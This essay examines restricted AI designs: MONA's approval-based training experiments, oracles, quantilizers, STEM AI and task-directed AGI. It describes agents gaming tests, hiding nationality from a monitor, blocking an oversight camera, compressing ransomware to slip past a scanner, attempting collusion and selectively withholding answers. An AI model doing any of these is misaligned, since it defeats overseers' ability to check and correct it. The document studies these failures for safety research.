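In the programming task, the model was told to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA's agent did better on separate tests that the agent hadn't written. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent called Python's sorting function.

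The second setting was about loans. The agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

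0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

MONA's agent reached roughly that limit. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by dwelling on missing information when the applicant was English. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's agent scored about the same.

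In the third setting, a simple program pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the program could block its view with one box and then score with both. A program trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single box and stopped. MONA also removed the behavior from a program that had started out blocking the camera every time.

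Farquhar and colleagues tried a fourth setting, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, since each could win half the auctions for almost nothing. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other but never settled on one, and ended up competing much as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a fault in the training set-up and treat the result as inconclusive.

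### A lower score on the wrong measure

Approval greatly lowered the scores that training was meant to raise, especially in the loan task, where accuracy fell from almost 100% to 70%. The loan agent lost nothing by the designers' own standard, because they didn't want it to use nationality. In the programming task, approval even improved the result.

But in all three settings, the longer view helps the agent only by letting it cheat. None contains a strategy that is both excellent and baffling, like AlphaGo's move 37, so none can measure the loss that Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry about. The loan task still gives an idea of how large that loss could be. In a medical version of the task, the forbidden clue might be a fair one that the overseer didn't recognise, such as an odd pattern in a blood test that always indicates a disease. An agent that learned to leave the pattern out of its notes would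 then misdiagnose 30% of patients instead of almost none. A direct test would need a task, such as Go, with a reliable score and some good moves that the overseer can't appreciate. Researchers could train one Go program on who wins and another on a mediocre player's ratings, then have them play each other.

Developers can give an agent an amount of foresight between one step and unlimited. Farquhar and colleagues also let the agent count its real rewards for the next few steps, with approval covering everything after that. In the grid, a longer horizon tended to make the agent better at the task and also more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent learned the trick. In practice, developers won't know how complicated the shortest trick is.

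A longer horizon doesn't always help, even by the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the better path and gains 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and loses 91. An agent that looks all the way to the end can never do worse than either, so restricting the horizon can in principle reduce reward, but the loss needn't shrink steadily as developers relax the restriction.

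### Paying for the judgements

In the experiments, the language model took at most two steps, and judging them required negligible compute. An agent that operates a computer all day takes many more. In the comments on a post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader imagined a training run of ten trillion tokens, divided into a trillion basic actions. For each action, one model would argue that it was good, another would argue that it was bad, and a third would decide, using 10,000 tokens in total. That is 1,000 tokens of judging for every token of acting. To keep the overhead within the 1% that Christiano had in mind, the judges could evaluate only one action in 100,000.

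Rohin Shah, one of MONA's designers, thought this was more than such an agent would need. The developers could let it take perhaps 100 basic actions before each judgement, which would cut the ratio to about ten to one even if the debates stayed the same length. For a weak agent, he would drop the debate and use a person or a single language model as overseer. Larger steps give the agent more room to do harm within one step, which MONA does nothing to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, so a strongly superhuman agent may be limited to very short steps.

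The reader also feared that the agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. Shah expected a milder problem, a somewhat inefficient agent that sometimes clicks the wrong links. For example, an agent booking a table might click on the menu because its overseer wasn't paying attention, but the overseer would then approve of going back and wouldn't immediately make the same mistake again. He recommended letting the overseer see the screen after each click to prevent careless errors. He declined to say how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

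Another proposal is to tell human raters to prefer steps they can follow. A rater would score a leap of reasoning she doesn't understand below a longer route to the same conclusion, even when the leap is correct. This deliberately makes the agent less efficient, since it has to take extra steps.

### Approval from a trained model

Because people can't judge every action, most of the approval will have to come from a model trained on a sample of their ratings. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests a simple version of this in the grid with the camera. Heath, an independent researcher, trained two small classifiers on samples of play, one to estimate the chance that the agent was behaving as intended and the other to estimate the chance that it was cheating. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. The table compares Heath's best run with the results Google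 DeepMind had released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never cheated, but about 88% of the time it didn't do the task either. This fits the objection that safe agents are useless, but Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million. More training might make the agent useful, or it might teach the agent to cheat. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs, so it's unclear how much luck affected them.

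Heath also warns against reading too much into the absence of cheating, because an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent any strategy. So the experiment doesn't establish that learned approval is safe, and it measures the capability lost to learned approval only for a very short training run on a four-by-four board. It gives no direct evidence about language models.

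### Whether developers train this way

No leading developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its main models with MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues advise against doing so for now. They would increase monitoring first, since people can probably still detect and correct the tricks that current systems learn. They think the case for MONA will strengthen as agents become more capable. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, and a basic scanner catches it. But if developers penalize the agent in ordinary training when the scanner flags an email, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which breeds resistant bacteria.

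Some common training methods partly implement approval. Developers have long trained chatbots on human ratings of individual replies, which is close to approval with a single step. This has produced flattery, a single-step fault that MONA can't fix. Researchers also use process supervision, which rewards individual steps of a model's reasoning. Unless training stops passing later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent only learns to follow a process that looks good while still pursuing the outcome, as the loan agent did. Even with MONA, an overseer who learns how earlier actions turned out may let that information influence her ratings over repeated rounds of training.

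Commercial incentives also work against the method. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will often produce an agent that looks worse than one trained normally with the same supervision. A company that compares the two on training reward will therefore choose the ordinary one. It would notice the advantage of MONA's agent only if it also had a good test kept out of training, as Farquhar and colleagues had for programming. Nobody has such a test for many open-ended jobs, which are the jobs they designed the method for.

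Sebastian Farquhar hopes that a coalition will eventually back good-enough designs over ones that push for every possible gain, provided people feel they can still have the nice things they want. He calls this a gamble. Christiano wanted to avoid depending on such a coalition, so the loss of capability has to be small enough that a company would accept it even when its rivals don't.

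## Whether the objection defeats every restricted design

Approval is only one of the limits people have proposed for a powerful AI. Other designs would let it answer questions but not act, keep it close to ordinary human behaviour, or teach it physics and nothing about people. The objection that the limit that makes the AI safe also makes it useless applies to each of these, but it is much stronger against some designs than others.

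### An oracle that reports one bit

In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky and others imagine a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding problems with it. Bob points out that the AI will stick to answering questions only if its builders give it exactly that goal, which is hard to write down. He also thinks answers are much less useful than actions. An AI that built its own nanotechnology could protect people from other AIs. People could get the same protection by asking a question-answering AI how to build the nanotechnology, but they would then be trusting it just as much.

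Alice responds by adding restrictions. She seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs the AI inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about people or its hardware, and lets it send only a few bits at a fixed time. The AI would use those bits to choose the better of two policies for getting humanity out of danger. Bob replies that a hostile AI could still use that choice to steer the world towards another hostile AI.

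So Alice restricts the questions too, giving the AI a mathematical statement to prove from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of modern mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work. The AI can't make a false statement provable, so it can affect the answer only by failing to supply a proof.

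Bob then asks how the theorem-proving AI would save the world. Alice says it could take mathematics 200 years beyond what people could do alone. Bob doubts that this would help much with alignment, because MIRI's researchers spend their time working out which theorems they want and are almost never stuck waiting for a proof. He says their field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead if they had had the box from the beginning. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, and Bob answers that this would give it many ways to influence how people design later AIs.

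Arbital says that anyone who proposes a restricted AI should explain exactly how they would use it to save the world, because the details often reveal that the plan is unsafe or useless. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that every restricted design fails. Alice couldn't think of a use in one conversation, and MIRI's research is an unusual test of how useful theorems are, since proofs are more useful to people who need secure software.

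Bob's complaint also differs from the objection about approval. Alice's safety argument would still hold if the oracle were far more intelligent than anyone alive. If the oracle is useless, it is because almost nothing gets out of the box.

### Getting designs out of the box

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replies directly to Yudkowsky's 2022 list and proposes a way to get more use out of a boxed AI without giving it any choice. Suppose people can describe what they want so precisely that a program can check whether a design meets the description. Many designs may pass, and a hostile AI could pick a harmful one. People therefore ask for the shortest design that passes, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short, so that only one design fits the request.

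People can extract a design from the AI one bit at a time, starting by asking whether a design of a given length begins with 0. If one does, they ask whether one begins with 00. If none does, the first bit must be 1, so they ask whether one begins with 10, and so on. A design of 10,000 bits takes about 10,000 questions. When the answer is yes, the AI can show the checker a design, but showing that no such design exists is much harder. For that, the proposal relies on interactive proofs, in which a checker with modest computing power asks random questions of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In principle, such a checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution took.

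Whether the box is useful enough then depends on what people can specify. According to the proposal, the box could almost certainly find proofs, design software and break codes, but none of this would be pivotal, and news of it would probably attract more investment in AI. Designing nanotechnology would be pivotal, but nobody knows whether people could write the mathematical description needed. If the description left something out, even a correct answer could be dangerous without anyone intending it.

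*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* met the same difficulty. It gives 20 uses, including a chatbot that is provably helpful, harmless and honest. Readers objected that stating such requests formally is the hard part, and that an AI able to do this would be more than a theorem prover. The list's author guessed that two or three of the uses would be practical before AI became vastly more capable, and said the list was meant only to refute the claim that provers wouldn't help at all.

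The AI can also still withhold answers, and it might do so selectively to push its questioners towards a plan it prefers. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this potentially fatal. People could commit to a list of questions in advance, but they would need to know most of the plan already to write a list that leads to a pivotal act.

### Quantilizers

People can calculate the guarantee threshold for Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. The quantilizer starts with ordinary actions, weighted for example by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it behaves like the person, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

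Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. So, counting harm as zero or more,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action.

This holds even if developers have specified the goal badly. Suppose that one in a million ordinary attempts at a task ends in catastrophe. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of attempts causes a catastrophe at most 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 attempts. If it picks from the top billionth, the formula gives a limit of 1,000, which offers no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. Catastrophic attempts are a thousand times as common as attempts in the top billionth, so they could fill it completely.

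If the ordinary chance of catastrophe is p and developers will accept a chance of at most ε, q must be at least p/ε. If p is one in a million, Yudkowsky's standard of just under 50% allows a q of about two in a million, which is roughly as selective as taking the best of 500,000 ordinary attempts.

A quantilizer's usefulness depends on how rare good attempts are. If a fraction u of ordinary attempts would do the job, q has to be about as small as u, or most of the quantilizer's choices will fail. The limit on the chance of catastrophe is then p/u. If p is one in a million and one in 10,000 of a researcher's ideas would be a real advance, the quantilizer can find such an idea with at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, provided its ranking puts the good ideas at the top. But if only one human attempt in a trillion would produce a working nanomachine, p/u is a million and there is no guarantee.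 Taylor's design therefore escapes the objection only when successes are much more common than catastrophes among the things people would ordinarily try.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a similar tradeoff in a different setting. Its agent explores a small world where some places report a false reward, then settles at random in one of the places whose reported reward is above a cut-off. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best cut-off is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of places that report falsely, which is 0.9 if 1% do and 0.5 if 25% do. When the places that report falsely could make up the whole group above the cut-off, the guarantee is again empty.

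Long projects are harder for quantilizers. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the increase in risk can compound at each step. Suppose a project has six steps and one in a million ordinary runs of the whole project is catastrophic. If the quantilizer picks from the top 10% at every step, a given run can become ten times likelier each time, or a million times likelier overall, so the limit on risk no longer gives any protection. If it picks once from the top 10% of complete plans, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in 100,000, but it can't adjust the plan to surprises.

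Developers also need an accurate model of ordinary behaviour, so they face Yudkowsky's difficulty about imitation. If their model gives catastrophic plans 50 times the weight that people do, the limit on the risk of catastrophe is also 50 times higher. An advocate of risk-averse AIs, a related idea, described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

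### An AI that knows only science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers limiting what the AI knows. Developers would train "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the model's internals to make sure it thought about nothing else. It would then be much less able to trick people, because it wouldn't understand them.

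Hubinger doesn't think the training would be enough by itself. He expects that, taken to the limit, it would favour models with aims that conflict with ours. A model that reasons only about science might also build another model that reasons about people. So developers would have to prevent the model from pursuing goals internally, or ensure that it never considered anything beyond the immediate problem. He thinks either might be easier with a model that doesn't represent people.

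The safety argument can therefore hold for an AI with very high ability in physics, even though it can fail for one with low ability in psychology. Some tasks need a lot of the first ability and little of the second. Hubinger mentions protein folding and nanotechnology, and thinks the results could cure major illnesses or even give the AI's owners a decisive advantage over everyone else. That might be pivotal by Yudkowsky's standard.

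Hubinger thinks STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't do alignment research, because it is safe only while it avoids thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. He worries that the technology it invented would make dangerous AI easier to build without making aligned AI more likely. Developers could use it for work that helps alignment indirectly, such as emulating human brains, but he is unsure how much this would help.

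If STEM AI works at all, it therefore passes Yudkowsky's test of usefulness but fails the test set by Leike, who wants a research assistant. Hubinger's 2020 assessment has had little practical testing, because leading developers have since trained their main models on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Yudkowsky's own limited design

Yudkowsky himself favours a restricted AI for the first pivotal act. Arbital calls it a task-directed AGI, the later name for the genie he defended against Christiano. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The alternative to a task-directed AGI is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues good long-term outcomes on its own authority.

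A task-directed AI carries out orders that it can complete with limited effort, so it has no reason to keep going afterward. It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a sovereign AI would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A task-directed AI can also question its users before and during the work. Its builders have to describe only one task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, rather than everything people value. According to Arbital, these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" while leaving the AI enough power for a pivotal act.

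Yudkowsky doesn't think the objection defeats every restricted design. The limits he proposes apply to how much the AI tries to achieve and how much of the world it disturbs. They don't require the overseer to understand the AI's methods, so the AI may use physics nobody has discovered as long as the side effects stay small. An approval-bounded agent couldn't do this unless its overseer learned the physics first.

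But this freedom means that the overseer's judgement no longer protects anyone from a bad method. Developers would need other protections, which Arbital lists as open problems. These include making an AI that stops after painting one car pink, keeping its side effects small, and getting it to consult its users without manipulating them. Nobody knows the guarantee threshold of a task-directed AI, because nobody has a complete safety argument for one. Yudkowsky is therefore comparing a design whose limits people understand fairly well with one that would be much better if several unsolved problems were solved. He might reply that approval-bounded designs are no closer to working at the level that a pivotal act requires.

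Arbital also warns that the owners of a task-directed AI could be tempted to misuse it for as long as it obeyed them, whereas a sovereign's builders are dangerous mainly while they are building it.

### When the argument is valid

If capability is measured on one scale, and an AI is safe only up to level 5 and useful only from level 8, no AI is both. The same numbers may not conflict if they measure different abilities. Suppose a task requires level 8 in engineering, and the safety argument holds as long as the AI stays below level 5 in understanding people. An AI at level 8 in engineering and level 2 in understanding people meets both conditions.

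Yudkowsky answers that such an AI is hard to build. Arbital's *Limited AGI* points out that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, which its builders could set at different levels. Gaining more ability also helps with almost any task, so they would have to suppress the tendency to seek it throughout the system. If one general skill underlies every ability, a single scale is a fair approximation. But in 2026, models that solve extremely hard mathematical problems still do poor open-ended research, so abilities can develop unevenly. This doesn't always help, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they still needed help with a day's research.

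The two thresholds must also concern the same ability. For the provability oracle they don't, because its safety depends on the width of the output channel, however clever the AI is. They may not for approval either, because the guarantee threshold depends on the task. An overseer with a proof checker can safely accept proofs from an agent of any ability, so her guarantee threshold is far higher for mathematics than for writing persuasive letters. A comparison is fair only if it uses the threshold for the work she wants done.

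Finally, the argument assumes that combining limited systems gains nothing. Yudkowsky doesn't quite believe this, since his own design combines people who choose the tasks with an AI that carries them out. In their exchange about genies, Christiano took this to mean that people would supply abilities the AI lacked. Yudkowsky replied that people also have to direct an AI more competent than they are, because people may have better values and may, for instance, be more reluctant to give in to blackmail. A STEM AI could do the engineering while people handled the diplomacy. But Yudkowsky doubts that limited parts can produce superhuman thinking and remain safe. The six-step project supports him to some extent, because the quantilizer's guarantee disappeared even though every step was only mildly selective.

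Even where these assumptions fail, Bob can compare one design with another. Suppose people have a 5% chance of building a genie safely, and a safe genie would end the danger 80% of the time, for a 4% chance of success. If they have a 60% chance of building an oracle safely and it would end the danger 5% of the time, the chance is 3%, so Bob is right to prefer the genie. But if someone finds a use for the oracle that raises the 5% to 10%, its chance of success becomes 6% and it is the better choice. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but the example shows that a restricted design needn't be completely safe or certain to work to be worth building.

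In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible to solve with 100 years and unlimited retries, so his objection concerns what people can manage before someone builds a dangerous AI.

### Whether it proves too much

A critic of the objection could say that supervised people have done important work, so needing approval doesn't make workers useless. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, for example, helped build the first atomic bombs under General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who directed the project but couldn't have checked their calculations himself.

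MIRI can answer that Groves was about as intelligent as the people he directed, and that he could ask one group of physicists to check another. Being human himself, he also understood what physicists want, and no physicist could have overpowered everyone else. An overseer has none of these advantages over an AI that thinks far better than any person.

This is a good answer, but it gives up the broad version of the objection. People can usefully supervise work they don't understand if they have help from others who do. Christiano proposes to supply that help through amplification, so the question is again whether his teams can keep up with the agents they oversee. Groves's example also suggests that overseers don't need to follow each step, since he approved the work partly because he trusted the scientists and their criticism of each other.

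The same project shows the limits of such trust. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, did excellent calculations for his supervisors and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Several of the people who judged his work were at least as able as he was, but none of them noticed the spying, because approving his work revealed nothing about what else he was doing with it.

Child kings are a better test of a large gap in ability, since they had to rely on adults whose decisions they couldn't judge. For Edward V of England and Louis XV of France, the boy's approval had little to do with how the adult governing for him behaved. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became Edward's protector in 1483, when the king was 12, and took the throne within three months. Philippe of Orléans governed for Louis, who became king at five, and gave up the regency in 1723 when Louis came of age.
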